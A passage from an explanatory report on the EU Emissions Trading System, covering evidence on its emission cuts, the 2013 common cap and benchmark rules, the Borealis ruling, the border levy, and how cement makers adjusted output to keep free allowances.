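- Governments may subsidise regulated plants more than others, or less. Mulier, Ovaere and Stimpfle (2024), in *Emission Trading and Overlapping Environmental Support*, collected 24,000 cases of state aid to study how such support interacts with the trading system.
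- If unregulated firms take over production from regulated ones, their emissions rise and the estimated cut is too large.
- If the carbon price raises electricity prices and both groups save energy as a result, the estimate leaves out that saving and is too small.

### Whole sectors as a control group

Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, compared whole sectors in 25 countries, which allowed them to include power stations. They used a generalised synthetic control, a method that here uses emissions from unregulated sectors to estimate what the regulated sectors would have emitted without the trading system.

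1. Using only the unregulated sectors, estimate how emissions vary with economic output and with shocks common to many countries.
2. Using data from before the trading system, estimate how strongly the regulated sectors in each country respond to those shocks.
3. Combine the two to predict the regulated sectors' emissions after the start, and subtract the prediction from actual emissions.

The regulated sectors emitted 11.5% less than predicted in 2008–2016, with a 95% range of 5.4% to 16.9%. With 2005 as the starting year, they emitted 8.1% less than predicted on average. Bayer and Aklin estimate the total saving in 2008–2016 at 1.2 billion tonnes, about 7.5% of the emissions the system covered. This is lower than 11.5% probably because the 11.5% figure is an average in which a small country counts as much as Germany.

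Bayer and Aklin ran two useful checks. When they pretended that the system had started up to five years earlier or later, they did not find the same break. They also found no fall in transport emissions, which the system did not cover. But the transport result cannot show that, without a carbon price, emissions from power stations would have followed the same path as those from cars and homes. Bogachev and Venmans criticise the design for assuming this, since industry was shrinking as a share of the economy anyway and some shocks hit it especially hard.

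The treatment of renewable energy has a similar weakness. Bayer and Aklin report that adding renewable electricity production to the model barely changes the result. But the model estimates the effect of renewables from the unregulated sectors, and a new wind farm does little to emissions from cars or farms, so the model can miss most of the coal that the wind farm displaces. It can likewise understate the effect of the fall in economic output in 2009, when emissions inside the system fell almost three times as fast as those outside. The second step corrects for some of this, provided the regulated sectors responded to earlier shocks in the same way. The 1.2 billion tonnes may well include some savings caused by subsidies and the recession.

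Biancalani and colleagues (2024), whose work Bogachev and Venmans review, instead built their comparison from industrial emissions in seven countries outside Europe, including the United States and Japan. They estimated an average cut of 15.4%, reaching roughly 35% by 2020. Both groups in this comparison consist of industry, but they differ in other ways. For example, Europe had a debt crisis in 2010–2012, and some of the other countries had climate policies too.

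### The estimates side by side

Bogachev and Venmans extended the four-country plant comparison to 2023. They matched each regulated plant with up to three unregulated plants that were in the same country and had similar emissions, and excluded plants without a close match. The sample therefore consists mainly of smaller plants, although the larger ones in it cut emissions slightly more than the smaller ones. The last five rows of the table give their reported results.

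| Study | Comparison | Place and period | Estimated change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer and Aklin | Unregulated sectors | 25 EU states, 2008–2016 | −11.5% |
| Colmer and colleagues | Matched manufacturers | France, 2005–2012 | −14% in Phase I, −16% in Phase II |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Matched plants | France, Netherlands, Norway, UK, 2005–2012 | About −10% |
| Bogachev and Venmans | Matched plants, mostly smaller | The same four countries, 2008–2023 | −12% in Phase II, −18% in Phase III, −41% in 2021–2023 |
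| Biancalani and colleagues | Industry in seven other countries | EU, to 2020 | −15.4% on average |
| Petrick and Wagner | Matched plants or firms | Germany, 2007–2010 | −20% |
| Klemetsen and colleagues | Matched plants or firms | Norway, Phase II | −30%, from a small sample |
| Jaraite and Di Maria | Matched plants or firms | Lithuania, 2005–2010 | No reduction |
| Calel | Matched plants or firms | UK, 2005–2012 | No effect |

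Chance alone could explain many of these differences. The 95% range for the French Phase II result runs from about 2% to 27%, which covers most of the other estimates. The German result is particularly uncertain because, according to Colmer and colleagues, a later study by Gerster and colleagues (2021) found no cut there.

The studies also differ in what they measure and in their baselines. Colmer and colleagues compare percentage changes, so a small firm counts as much as a large one, whereas Bogachev and Venmans use a method that gives large emitters more weight. Bogachev and Venmans measure cuts relative to 2003–2007 and assume that the trial phase had little effect. If French firms had already cut emissions by 14% in those years, this baseline would understate the total effect.

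The disagreement about timing is more troubling. Colmer and colleagues find the largest cuts around 2007 and 2008, and a weaker effect afterwards. In the four-country study, most of the cuts came towards the end of Phase II, when the price was falling. Studies can therefore find similar average cuts but support quite different accounts of how companies responded to the price.

Most plant-level studies stop in 2012, so there is less evidence for 2013–2017, when allowances were cheapest. Bogachev and Venmans' 18% estimate for Phase III is the main exception, but it also covers 2018–2020, when allowances were more expensive. From 2015 the four governments gradually introduced stricter policies for unregulated companies, so the estimate increasingly compares the trading system with other climate policies instead of with no policy.

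The 41% reduction for 2021–2023 comes from a period when prices were much higher. In its announcement of the study, the Grantham Research Institute (2026) equates this to around 800 million tonnes a year. That implies emissions would otherwise have been about 1,950 million tonnes a year, close to the entire system's emissions in 2005. The institute seems to have applied a result from mostly small industrial plants in four countries to every large power station and steelworks in Europe, which the study's design does not support.

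According to an online summary, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes and found that at least 17 schemes had reduced emissions, by 5% to 21%. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find an effect, lowered the range to 4–15%. The European estimates are broadly in line with this, but combining studies cannot remove a bias that they share. The researchers call for better methods in the Potsdam Institute's press release *Carbon pricing works*, and note that their evidence does not yet cover the recent rise in carbon prices.

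It is reasonable to conclude from this evidence that the trading system cut emissions at regulated plants by around 10% in Phase II. Most of the fall in emissions had other causes. Colmer and colleagues, whose estimate is relatively high, attribute only 28–47% of the fall in French industrial emissions in 2005–2012 to the system.

### Why companies might cut emissions at a low price

Bayer and Aklin argue that companies responded to the price they expected in the future. The system was part of EU law and legislators were likely to tighten it, so a company planning a new boiler had reason to consider more than the current price.

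Expected price rises can more than double the value of the allowances saved by a long-lived investment. Suppose a more efficient boiler saves 1,000 tonnes a year for 20 years and an allowance costs €5. If the company discounts future income at 10% a year and expects the price to stay at €5, the saved allowances are worth about €43,000 today. If it expects the price to rise by 10% a year, reaching about €34 after 20 years, they are worth €100,000.

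But the company could instead buy 20,000 allowances now for €100,000 and keep them. If the boiler costs over €100,000 extra after fuel savings, buying allowances is the cheaper way to prepare for a high carbon price. When companies can bank allowances, expected scarcity therefore explains cheap cuts much better than expensive ones. Bayer and Aklin do not measure companies' expectations, and Koch and colleagues suggest that traders doubted future caps, which would have made them expect less scarcity. A company may still prefer the boiler if it distrusts the carbon market or does not want to hold allowances for 20 years.

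The French data offer some indirect support. Regulated firms invested more in cleaner production equipment. Their total capital also rose, by about 8% in Phase I and 10% in Phase II, although the evidence for this rise is weaker. Their emissions rose slightly in 2006, after news of the surplus had also lowered the price of Phase II allowances. Colmer and colleagues suggest that some firms postponed investments until that price recovered in 2007, but they call this speculation.

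Another possible explanation is that companies switched from coal or oil to gas. Among the French manufacturers, the share of emissions from gas did not change significantly, nor did the share of energy that firms bought as electricity. Power stations can switch more easily, but whether they do depends on the current allowance price. At €5 an allowance, the gas plant in the earlier example would gain only €2 per MWh over coal, which is enough to change which plant runs only if their other costs are already close. According to Bogachev and Venmans, Eslahi and colleagues (2024) estimated a 19% cut in electricity emissions in Phase III. Eslahi and colleagues predicted emissions from demand, weather, fuel prices, renewable output and other policies, without a comparison group of unregulated power stations.

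The trading system may also have made managers notice savings they had overlooked. In 2009 researchers interviewed managers at 140 French manufacturers, 92 of them in the system. More than 30% said they had improved heating, recovered waste heat or made similar changes. Regulated firms were more likely to report better use of process heat, but this does not show that the system was the cause.

Many managers also required an energy-saving investment to pay for itself quickly. The median limit they gave, when asked about projects they had rejected, was three years. Suppose a heat-recovery unit costs €325,000 and each year saves €100,000 of gas and 800 tonnes of emissions. Without a carbon price, it takes 3.25 years to pay back, so a manager with a three-year limit rejects it. At €5 an allowance, the payback time is still 3.1 years. At €15, the yearly saving rises to €112,000 and the payback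 time falls to 2.9 years, which is within the limit. A modest carbon price can thus change the decision on a project that was nearly acceptable. The fuel savings also help explain why emissions fell without an obvious loss of output.

Many companies seem not to have treated free allowances as economic theory assumes. A fixed grant should leave the incentive to cut emissions unchanged. In the four-country study, however, plants with more allowances than emissions did not cut emissions significantly. Cutting emissions leaves a plant with spare allowances, so one would expect plants with a surplus to have made larger cuts. According to Bogachev and Venmans, De Jonghe and colleagues (2020) found that after the price rise of 2017–2019, firms with relatively few free allowances cut emissions by 7% more than the others.

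Managers may pay more attention to an allowance they must buy than to one they could sell. This is probably part of the explanation, though the evidence is only indirect. But governments gave free allowances most generously to industries facing foreign competition, and those industries may also have had fewer cheap ways to cut emissions.

### Patents, jobs and relocation

Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) found that the system encouraged regulated companies to patent more low-carbon technologies. Later accounts disagree about the size of the effect, with the OECD giving 30% and Bayer and Aklin roughly 10%. Calel's later UK study found a 20–30% rise in research spending and 100–150 additional low-carbon patents, but no cut in emissions. Companies may develop a technology years before they install it, and a patent can also reduce emissions at plants that other companies own. Neither effect would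 appear in a short comparison of regulated and unregulated plants.

Researchers have found little sign of job losses. Among the French firms, the system raised employment by an estimated 4.6% in Phase II, but the 95% range runs from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 15%. Using company data from 31 countries, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no significant effect on jobs or profits, but they did find 15% higher revenue and 8% more fixed assets among regulated companies. A 15% revenue gain is surprisingly large for a modest carbon price. Electricity companies could raise their prices to reflect the value of allowances they had received free, which would explain some of it. The regulated companies may also have been growing faster for other reasons, in which case the comparison is less reliable for jobs and profits too.

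If companies had moved their most polluting work abroad, their imports should have risen. In France, regulated firms' imports were 4.5% higher in Phase II, a difference well within the margin of error. Colmer and colleagues calculated that even the largest plausible rise, 18.6%, would explain at most a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added. They followed only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so they could not directly observe a company that closed its French factory and opened another overseas. However, regulated firms were no more likely than others to drop out of the sample.

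These results come from years when manufacturers received most of their allowances free and the price was usually below €30. They are good evidence against the fear that any carbon price would drive industry out of Europe, but much weaker evidence of how a steelworks would respond to having to buy a large share of its allowances at €80.

### What happened to the allowances that companies saved

A plant that cuts its emissions by a tonne leaves one more allowance for someone else to use. Over the life of the system, the total is therefore:

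total emissions = allowances issued + credits used − allowances that nobody ever uses

The French estimate shows why banking matters. Colmer and colleagues calculate that the system cut industrial emissions in France by an average of 5.4 million tonnes a year in 2005–2012, or about 43 million tonnes in all. Roughly 16 million tonnes of that came in Phase I. Those cuts probably lowered total emissions permanently, because the market had a surplus at the end of 2007 and unused allowances expired. The other 27 million tonnes came in Phase II, when companies could keep spare allowances or sell them to a power station for later use, so later emissions may have offset those cuts.

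In the same way, Bayer and Aklin's 1.2 billion tonnes would have added 1.2 billion allowances to the surplus. If companies eventually use them all, the trading system will have only delayed those emissions. Delay has some value because it gives cleaner technology time to become cheaper and legislators time to lower later caps. Legislators may find that easier if companies have already shown that cuts are affordable. The Market Stability Reserve can make some of the reductions permanent by removing allowances from the market.

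Plants outside the system cannot serve as a control group for these effects, because all regulated plants draw on the same supply of allowances. Comparing plants can show whether the carbon price changed emissions in a given year. To estimate the change in total emissions, researchers must also predict how many of the saved allowances companies will use and what caps governments would have set without the savings.

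## 2013: One EU-wide cap, auctions and benchmarks replace national plans

Companies carried their two billion spare allowances into Phase III. In April 2009 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union had adopted *Directive 2009/29/EC* (2009), which replaced national allocation plans with one cap for the whole system from Phase III onwards. States had to auction every allowance they did not give away, and the same formula for free allowances applied in every country.

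### Why governments gave up their own totals

The official reasons for the change were fair competition and predictability. A 2007 review had concluded that common rules were necessary to avoid distorting competition within the EU and would make it easier to link the system with others abroad. Poland and Estonia won their court cases against the Commission five months after the directive, so those rulings cannot have been a reason for it.

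A common cap also removed each government's temptation to issue extra allowances to its own companies. Governments could more easily accept a strict total that applied to all of them.

The terms probably helped the reform pass, though it is unclear how much each concession influenced the vote. Governments would receive the auction revenue, and the Commission later estimated that they would auction 8.2 billion allowances in Phase III, about 52% of the cap. Industries facing foreign competition kept their free allowances, and some poorer states could continue giving free allowances to power stations.

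### How the Commission calculated the cap

The legislators derived the new cap from the old ones. They started from the average number of allowances issued per year in Phase II and lowered it by 1.74% of that average each year, counting from 2010, the middle of the period. They chose this rate to bring emissions in the system to 21% below their 2005 level by 2020. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 22 October 2010* (2010) contains the figures for 2013:

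- The Phase II average was 2,037.2 million allowances a year.
- The yearly cut was 1.74% of this, or 35.4 million.
- Three cuts, for 2011, 2012 and 2013, left 1,930.9 million.
- Activities that states had added during Phase II, and those joining in 2013, such as aluminium production, added 108.3 million.
- The cap was therefore 2,039.2 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 September 2013* (2013) raised the figure to 2,084.3 million, after Croatia had joined the EU and better data on Phase II had become available. The yearly cut rose to 38.3 million. Because the cut is a percentage of a fixed base, it stays the same in tonnes but grows as a share of the shrinking cap, from 1.8% in 2014 to 2.1% in 2020.

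The cap's decline had no end date. At its original rate, the cap would have reached zero in the late 2060s, but legislators have since made the decline steeper. Under the national plans, there was no cap for the next period until governments and the Commission had settled it, whereas the new cap would keep falling even if they failed to agree.

The new formula's weakness was its starting level, which carried forward the optimistic growth forecasts behind the Phase II caps. For plants already in the system, the 2010 calculation gave 1,931 million allowances for 2013, but emissions in 2012 were only 1,867 million tonnes. Phase III therefore began with a cap above actual emissions, and companies already held a surplus of allowances.

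### From past output to free allowances

The common formula for an existing industrial plant was:

free allowances = past output × benchmark × leakage factor × correction factor

Past output is what the plant produced in a base period before Phase III, so the grant did not rise with every extra tonne it made. The benchmark is the number of allowances per tonne of product. The leakage factor was 1 for industries the Commission considered likely to lose business to countries with looser climate rules. For other industries it was 0.8 in 2013 and fell in equal steps to 0.3 in 2020. The cross-sectoral correction factor cut all grants by the same percentage to keep their total below a ceiling.

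Suppose a cement works made 1 million tonnes a year of clinker, the burnt limestone mixture that goes into cement. The benchmark for grey clinker was 0.766, and the original correction factors were 94.27% for 2013 and 82.44% for 2020.

| Free allowances for the cement works | 2013 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Past output × benchmark | 766,000 | 766,000 |
| Final grant, on the leakage list | 722,125 | 631,477 |
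| Final grant, if clinker were not on the list | 577,700 | 189,443 |

If the works emitted 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker and kept its output steady, it had to buy about 128,000 allowances for 2013 and 219,000 for 2020. Even a works that exactly matched the benchmark would have been 135,000 allowances short in 2020, because of the correction factor.

### Drawing a benchmark from the best plants

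The starting point for a benchmark was the average emissions per tonne of product at the most efficient 10% of European plants in 2007–2008. If 50 plants made a product and the best five emitted 0.72, 0.75, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.81 tonnes per tonne of product, the starting point would be 0.766.

The data came from industry associations, governments, published sources and a survey of plants, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 April 2011* (2011). Companies were therefore again an important source of the figures that determined their grants. But they had less to gain from exaggerating than under the national plans, because a company that overstated its emissions would also raise the benchmark for its competitors.

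The Commission aimed to have one benchmark per product, whatever fuel or process a plant used, and to put direct substitutes under the same benchmark. A coal-fired kiln and a gas-fired kiln with the same output therefore received the same number of allowances. This was a clear improvement on national rules that had given new coal plants more allowances than gas plants. Where a product benchmark was impractical, the Commission used "fallback" benchmarks based on units of heat or fuel.

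### Who kept free allowances

Most electricity generation lost its free allowances in 2013 because power companies could pass the carbon cost on to customers. If a gas plant that emits 0.35 tonnes per MWh sets the electricity price, an allowance price of €20 raises the price of power by €7 per MWh, even if the plant received its allowances free. The company keeps the €7 as a windfall profit. A steelmaker that competes with producers outside Europe may be unable to pass on its carbon cost.

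Free allowances were still available for electricity from waste gases, and poorer states could choose to give them to power generators. District heating and efficient plants that produce both heat and power also kept free allowances for their heat, but these fell from 104 million in 2013 to 48 million in 2020.

For industry, the leakage list mattered most. Under the 2009 rules, an industry qualified if it passed any of these tests:

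- Carbon costs, including those passed on in electricity prices, would come to at least 5% of the industry's gross value added, and its trade intensity was above 10%.
- Carbon costs would come to at least 30% of gross value added.
- Trade intensity was above 30%.

Trade intensity is exports plus imports, divided by turnover plus imports. An industry with a turnover of €10 billion, exports of €2 billion and imports of €1.6 billion has a trade intensity of 3.6 / 11.6, or 31%. Such an industry qualified even if it emitted almost nothing. This is hard to justify, since a company with negligible carbon costs has no reason to move abroad to avoid them.

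The Commission had to run the cost tests with the average carbon price from its original impact assessment, so a collapse in the actual price did not remove any industry from the list. The Commission could add industries every year but reviewed the whole list only every five years.

At €20 an allowance, losing its place on the list would have cost the cement works in the example almost €9 million in 2020, so industries had good reason to lobby over the criteria. The directive required a discussion among heads of government before the Commission drew up each list.

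### The correction factor and the Borealis ruling

The legislators did not want industry to take over the free allowances that power stations had lost. They therefore limited industry's free allowances to its share of past emissions. For 2013 the Commission calculated:

ceiling = (cap for plants already covered × industry's share of their 2005–2007 emissions) + emissions of newly covered plants

With its figures, the ceiling was (1,976.8 million × 34.78%) + 121.7 million = 809.3 million allowances. The correction factor of 94.27% implies that the rest of the formula would have given plants about 858 million. The ceiling fell each year with the cap while past output and the benchmarks stayed fixed, so the factor had to fall too.

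Borealis, OMV, Dow, Esso and other companies challenged their grants in Austrian, Dutch and Italian courts, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. On 28 April 2016, in *Borealis* (C-191/14), the Court declared the correction factor invalid. Its press release, *The Court declares invalid the maximum annual amount of free allowances* (2016), sets out two main findings.

The Court rejected the argument that emissions from power stations should count towards industry's ceiling. Including them would have raised the ceiling and given the companies more allowances.

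It did find a mistake in the formula's final term, which should have covered only plants that joined the system in 2013. Some governments had also reported emissions from new activities at plants already in the system. For example, a chemical works might have needed allowances for its boiler since 2005 but for its chemical process only since 2013. The process emissions should not have counted towards the ceiling. Differences between the language versions of the directive had contributed to the confusion.

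The companies had thus won their case over an error that had set the ceiling too high. On the day of the ruling, the trade news service Carbon Pulse estimated in *EU court declares invalid ETS free allocation for 2013-2020* that industry could lose up to 105 million allowances, or 1.6%. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/126* (2017) made a larger cut, lowering the factor to 89.21% for 2013 and 78.01% for 2020, about 5.4% below the original values.

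To protect companies that had relied on the old rules, the Court let existing grants stand and gave the Commission ten months to correct the factor. The new values applied only to decisions from 1 March 2017 that created or changed a grant, so few plants can have felt their full effect. At the lower factor, the cement works would have received 597,550 allowances for 2020 instead of 631,477. Two identical works could therefore receive different grants because officials had decided on them at different times, which brought back a little of the unequal treatment that the common rules were meant to end.

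### Disputes over definitions

Governments could no longer design their own national rules, a freedom that had helped Germany win its court case in 2007, or make exceptions for their own companies. Germany proposed extra allowances for seven plants to avoid "undue hardship", but the Commission refused in 2013 because the common rules contained no such provision.

Instead, governments and companies argued about what the rules covered. A blast furnace produces hot metal, or molten iron, which another company may refine into steel. Germany wanted to give that company the allowances. The Commission insisted that they belonged to the blast furnace, because the benchmark was for making hot metal and most of the emissions occurred at the furnace. *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 26 October 2016* (2016) also dealt with the hot-metal benchmark, in a Finnish case.

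These disputes can be worth millions to the companies involved, but they do much less damage than the old ones because they don't change the cap. When Poland or the UK asked for more allowances in Phase I, it was asking for a higher cap. Under the common rules, a company that wins a larger grant takes allowances from other companies or from the auctions.

The rules still let governments compete in one way, by compensating industries for carbon costs in electricity prices, within EU limits on state aid. Governments with strong budgets can do this more easily, so companies making the same product can still receive different support in different countries.

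### Updating the benchmarks

Legislators wanted benchmarks to follow technical progress. By 2016–2017 the best 10% of clinker plants had cut their emissions to 0.722 tonnes per tonne of clinker. The Commission extrapolated from this improvement to set a benchmark of 0.693 for 2021–2025. The rules also require a minimum reduction, so the hot-metal benchmark fell by 3%, from 1.328 to 1.288, although the best plants had not improved.

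A plant's grant could rise even when its benchmark fell. The European Commission (2021) set the correction factor at 100% for 2021–2025, which meant no cut. With the same past output, the cement works would have received 693,000 allowances a year, almost 10% more than in 2020.

The benchmark update for 2026–2030 came late. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) is dated 26 June 2026, four days before the normal deadline for handing out that year's free allowances. Companies had made half a year's production decisions without knowing how many allowances they would receive. In its announcement of the draft, reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles in *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation*, the Commission expected free allowances to cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average. It also kept emissions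 from electricity use in 14 product benchmarks, which raised the value of free allowances by about €4 billion over the five years.

In July the European Commission proposed a further easing. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) describes higher fallback benchmarks for heat and fuel, worth €6 billion in 2026–2030, or about 63 million allowances at €95 each. These would come from a buffer of 3% of the cap that can go to industry before the correction factor applies. The cost would fall mainly on governments, which would otherwise have auctioned the allowances.

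Cleaner technology at a few plants can lower the benchmark for a whole industry. If the ten best plants each emit 0.7 tonnes per tonne of product and two of them switch to a process with no emissions, the average drops by 20%, although the other eight are as dirty as before. The Commission has proposed limiting benchmark reductions to between 0.3% and 2% a year in 2031–2040. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) argue in *Out of balance*, an assessment for the German research institute Öko-Institut, that even this range leaves companies too unsure of their future free allowances to finance clean plants easily. They suggest a uniform cut of, for example, 0.3% a year. Companies could plan for this more easily, but industries in which clean processes spread quickly would receive more and more allowances they did not need.

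### Replacing free allowances with a border levy

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is a levy on the emissions from making certain imported goods, including steel and cement. It counters carbon leakage by raising the cost of imports instead of lowering the cost of European production.

Suppose a European and a foreign cement plant both emit 0.85 tonnes per tonne of clinker, and an allowance costs €80. Without free allowances, the European plant pays €68 per tonne of clinker, and a levy of €68 on imports makes the foreign plant's cost equal. If the European plant still receives 0.693 free allowances per tonne, its net cost is only €12.56, and a levy of €68 would heavily favour it. The levy can therefore rise only as free allocation falls.

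Under current law, free allowances for these industries end by the mid-2030s. In July 2026 the Commission proposed to slow the phase-out and complete it in 2038. Graichen and colleagues estimate that the affected plants would receive 201 million free allowances in 2031–2035 instead of 95 million, and another 25 million in 2036–2040. These figures also reflect a higher cap that the Commission proposed at the same time.

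Exporters have the best case for a delay. The levy protects European steelmakers from imports but does not help their sales abroad, where competitors may pay no carbon price. But a delay would keep steel and cement cheaper for customers in Europe, who would have less reason to choose cleaner materials. Companies that had already invested in clean plants, expecting free allocation to end sooner, would also lose some of their advantage over competitors that had waited.

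In return, the Commission wants every company with free allowances to invest an amount equal to their value in cutting emissions in the EU from 2031. A company would receive 80% of its allowances once the authorities had approved its investment plan, and the rest after carrying it out. Officials would have to judge whether an investment was genuine and whether the company would have made it anyway.

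## 2013–2026: Newcomers, closures and changes in output under common rules

The common formula calculates free allowances from past output, which a new plant does not have. It also gives too many allowances to a plant whose output has since fallen sharply and too few to one whose output has grown. Since 2013, EU-wide rules have covered these cases, replacing the separate national reserves and closure rules of Phases I and II.

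### One reserve for the whole EU

Legislators set aside 5% of the Phase III cap, about 780 million allowances, for newcomers. They made 300 million of these available for demonstration projects, which left 480.2 million for companies. According to the online guide *EU ETS New Entrant Reserve (NER)*, companies could claim allowances for plants that started regulated activities, or significantly increased their capacity, after June 2011.

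*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) explains that officials calculated a new plant's grant from its capacity instead of its past output. At the clinker benchmark of 0.766 allowances per tonne, a new cement works with a capacity figure of 800,000 tonnes a year would receive about 613,000 allowances a year, before any general reductions.

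Industry representatives told Branger and colleagues that this method gave companies a reason to run a new plant unusually hard during the period that officials used to set its capacity figure. If the works above raised its figure by 10%, it would gain about 61,000 allowances a year for the rest of Phase III, worth almost €500,000 a year at €8 each.

Few companies claimed allowances from the New Entrants' Reserve. The table combines the European Commission's *Commission publishes first status update for New Entrants' Reserve (NER)* (2014), an update that Carbon Pulse reported about a third of the way through the phase, and a later Commission update (2017).

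| Date of update | Allowances claimed up to 2020 (millions) | Plants | Share of the 480.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 55.9 | 186 | 12% |
| About mid-2015 | 91.3 | 369 | 19% |
| January 2017 | 114.1 | 527 | 24% |

The first 186 plants claimed an average of 301,000 allowances each, and the next 341 averaged only 171,000, partly because later starters had fewer years of the phase left. Halfway through Phase III, 366 million allowances remained unclaimed, probably because the recession had left companies with idle kilns and little need to build more. Allowances still unclaimed in 2020 went into the Market Stability Reserve instead of to auction.

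### Selling newcomers' allowances to pay for projects

The NER300 programme took its name from the 300 million allowances that the European Investment Bank sold to fund demonstration projects. Its budget depended on the carbon price. The sale would have raised €6 billion at €20 an allowance, but only €2.4 billion at €8, about the price in 2012.

Newcomers left most of their own share of the reserve unclaimed, so the sale of the other 300 million allowances did not deprive them of any. The sale added to the surplus, because most of those allowances would probably have gone unclaimed too if they had stayed in the reserve.

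The EU still uses allowances to fund projects. NER300's successor, the Innovation Fund, started with 400 million allowances from Phase IV, 50 million unallocated ones from the Market Stability Reserve and any money left over from NER300, according to the European Commission. In July 2026 the Commission proposed using another 400 million to support industrial projects in 2028–2030. The law firm HSF Kramer puts this support at around €30 billion, assuming a price of about €75 per allowance. At the 2012 price, the same allowances would raise €3.2 billion.

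### The closure steps of Phase III

A plant that stopped operating in Phase III lost its free allowances. The rules also reduced a plant's free allowances in steps when its output fell far enough, so that a company couldn't keep them all by running the plant a few weeks a year.

| Output in the previous year, as a share of past output | Share of the grant that the plant kept |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 100% |
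| 25% to just under 50% | 50% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 25% |
| Under 10% | None |

Past output was the median annual output for 2005–2008 or for 2009–2010, whichever was higher. For many plants this meant the boom years before the crisis, so a plant's output could fall sharply without reducing its grant. For example, a cement works that had cut its clinker output from 1 million to 500,000 tonnes, and emitted 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, would emit 425,000 tonnes in 2013 and receive 722,000 allowances.

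A plant just below a step could gain a lot by producing slightly more. Branger and colleagues give the example of a plant with past output of 1 million tonnes of clinker that could sell only 400,000 in 2012. At that level it would lose half of its 2013 grant, or 361,000 allowances. Making another 100,000 tonnes would let it keep them but add 80,000 tonnes of emissions, leaving it 281,000 allowances better off. At €8 each, these were worth about €2.2 million, so the company could lose up to €22 on every extra tonne of clinker and still profit.

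### How cement makers stayed above the steps

Branger and colleagues examined whether companies did this in 2012, the first year whose output affected a grant under the new rule. They chose cement because carbon costs are high relative to its other costs and because demand had collapsed in several countries. Plant-level output was not public, so they inferred it from verified emissions, which closely follow clinker production. They then used the 2013 grants to check which side of a step each plant had ended up on.

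The sample covered 246 clinker plants, 117 of them in countries where cement consumption in 2011–2012 averaged less than 70% of its 2007 level, including Spain, Greece, Italy and Portugal. To estimate what each plant would have produced without the steps, the study used a regression based on national cement consumption, economic output and the plant's size, location and carbon intensity. It repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random variation to find the range of uncertainty.

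In the low-demand countries, 50 plants should have lost allowances, but only 20 did. Many plants finished 2012 just above the 25% and 50% steps, a pattern absent from the estimates without the rule. Some companies shifted production from busy plants to quiet ones, as three examples from the study show. The figures for these examples are each plant's emissions as a percentage of their past level. In these data, a plant at 45% or more had passed the 50% step for output.

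| Company | Plant | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 | 42% | 50% |
| Spanish | 2 | 57% | 46% |
| Spanish | 3 | 68% | 56% |
| Portuguese | 1 | 34% | 64% |
| Portuguese | 2 | 55% | 51% |
| Portuguese | 3 | 71% | 60% |
| Greek | 1 | 34% | 49% |
| Greek | 2 | 77% | 66% |
| Greek | 3 | 11% | 0% |

The Spanish company moved just enough production between its three plants to bring them all above the threshold. The Greek company brought its first plant above the threshold and stopped production at its third, which would have kept only a quarter of its allowances even if it had kept producing.

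Besides shifting production between plants, which did not change the total, companies made clinker that they would not otherwise have produced. Branger and colleagues estimate this excess at 6.4 million tonnes across Europe, or 5% of output, with a 95% range of 2.3 to 10.2 million. The extra clinker caused 5.8 million tonnes of emissions. Output was 28% higher in Spain and 56% higher in Greece than it would otherwise have been. The researchers found no clear effect on total production in countries with stronger demand.

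Companies exported some of the extra clinker. Net exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012, mostly to Latin America and Africa. The study attributes only 1.6 million tonnes of these exports to the steps, because falling demand at home would have raised exports anyway. Another 1.7 million tonnes went abroad in cement. The remaining 3.9 million tonnes of these countries' excess clinker probably went into stockpiles or into cement with a higher clinker content. Clinker causes most of cement's emissions, so a rule meant to stop companies from profiting from idle plants led some of them to make more polluting cement.

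The steps also failed to save many allowances:

| Rule for the 2013 grants | Free allowances for cement plants (millions) |
|---|---|
| Fixed grants, without steps | 144.5 |
| Steps, if companies had not changed their output | 123.2 |
| Steps, with companies' actual output | 138.1 |
| Grants in proportion to output | 98.2 |

Branger and colleagues conclude that the steps reduced free allocation to cement plants by 4%, while allocation in proportion to output would have reduced it by 32%. Companies kept about 15 million allowances by adjusting their output. After covering the extra emissions, they gained 9 million allowances, worth about €71 million, minus whatever they lost making and moving unwanted clinker.

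There is strong evidence that companies reacted to the steps. Executives had admitted it in interviews for an earlier study, and it is hard to think of another reason why so many plants would finish the year just above 25% or 50%. The tonnage is less certain, because it depends on the regression and the assumption that the extra clinker did not lower cement prices in Europe. The study also covers only one industry in one exceptionally bad year. But an allowance cost only €8 at the time, and a higher price would have made staying above the steps more profitable.

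### Grants that follow output

In Phase III, a plant that produced more with its existing equipment received no extra allowances, while a plant that produced less usually kept its full grant. In Phase IV, grants can rise or fall with output. Each year officials compare a plant's average output over the previous two years with the output used to set its grant. If the difference exceeds 15%, they change the grant in proportion. Extra allowances come from the new entrants' reserve, and allowances that plants lose go back into it.

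Suppose a cement works made 1 million tonnes of clinker a year in its base period and receives 693,000 allowances a year under the 2021–2025 benchmark. It emits 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker. Its output is unchanged through 2021, then falls or rises by 20% in 2022 and stays at the new level.

| Year | Grant if output falls by 20% | Grant minus emissions | Grant if output rises by 20% | Grant minus emissions |
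|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 693,000 | −157,000 | 693,000 | −157,000 |
| 2022 | 693,000 | +13,000 | 693,000 | −327,000 |
| 2023 | 693,000 | +13,000 | 693,000 | −327,000 |
| 2024 | 554,400 | −125,600 | 831,600 | −188,400 |

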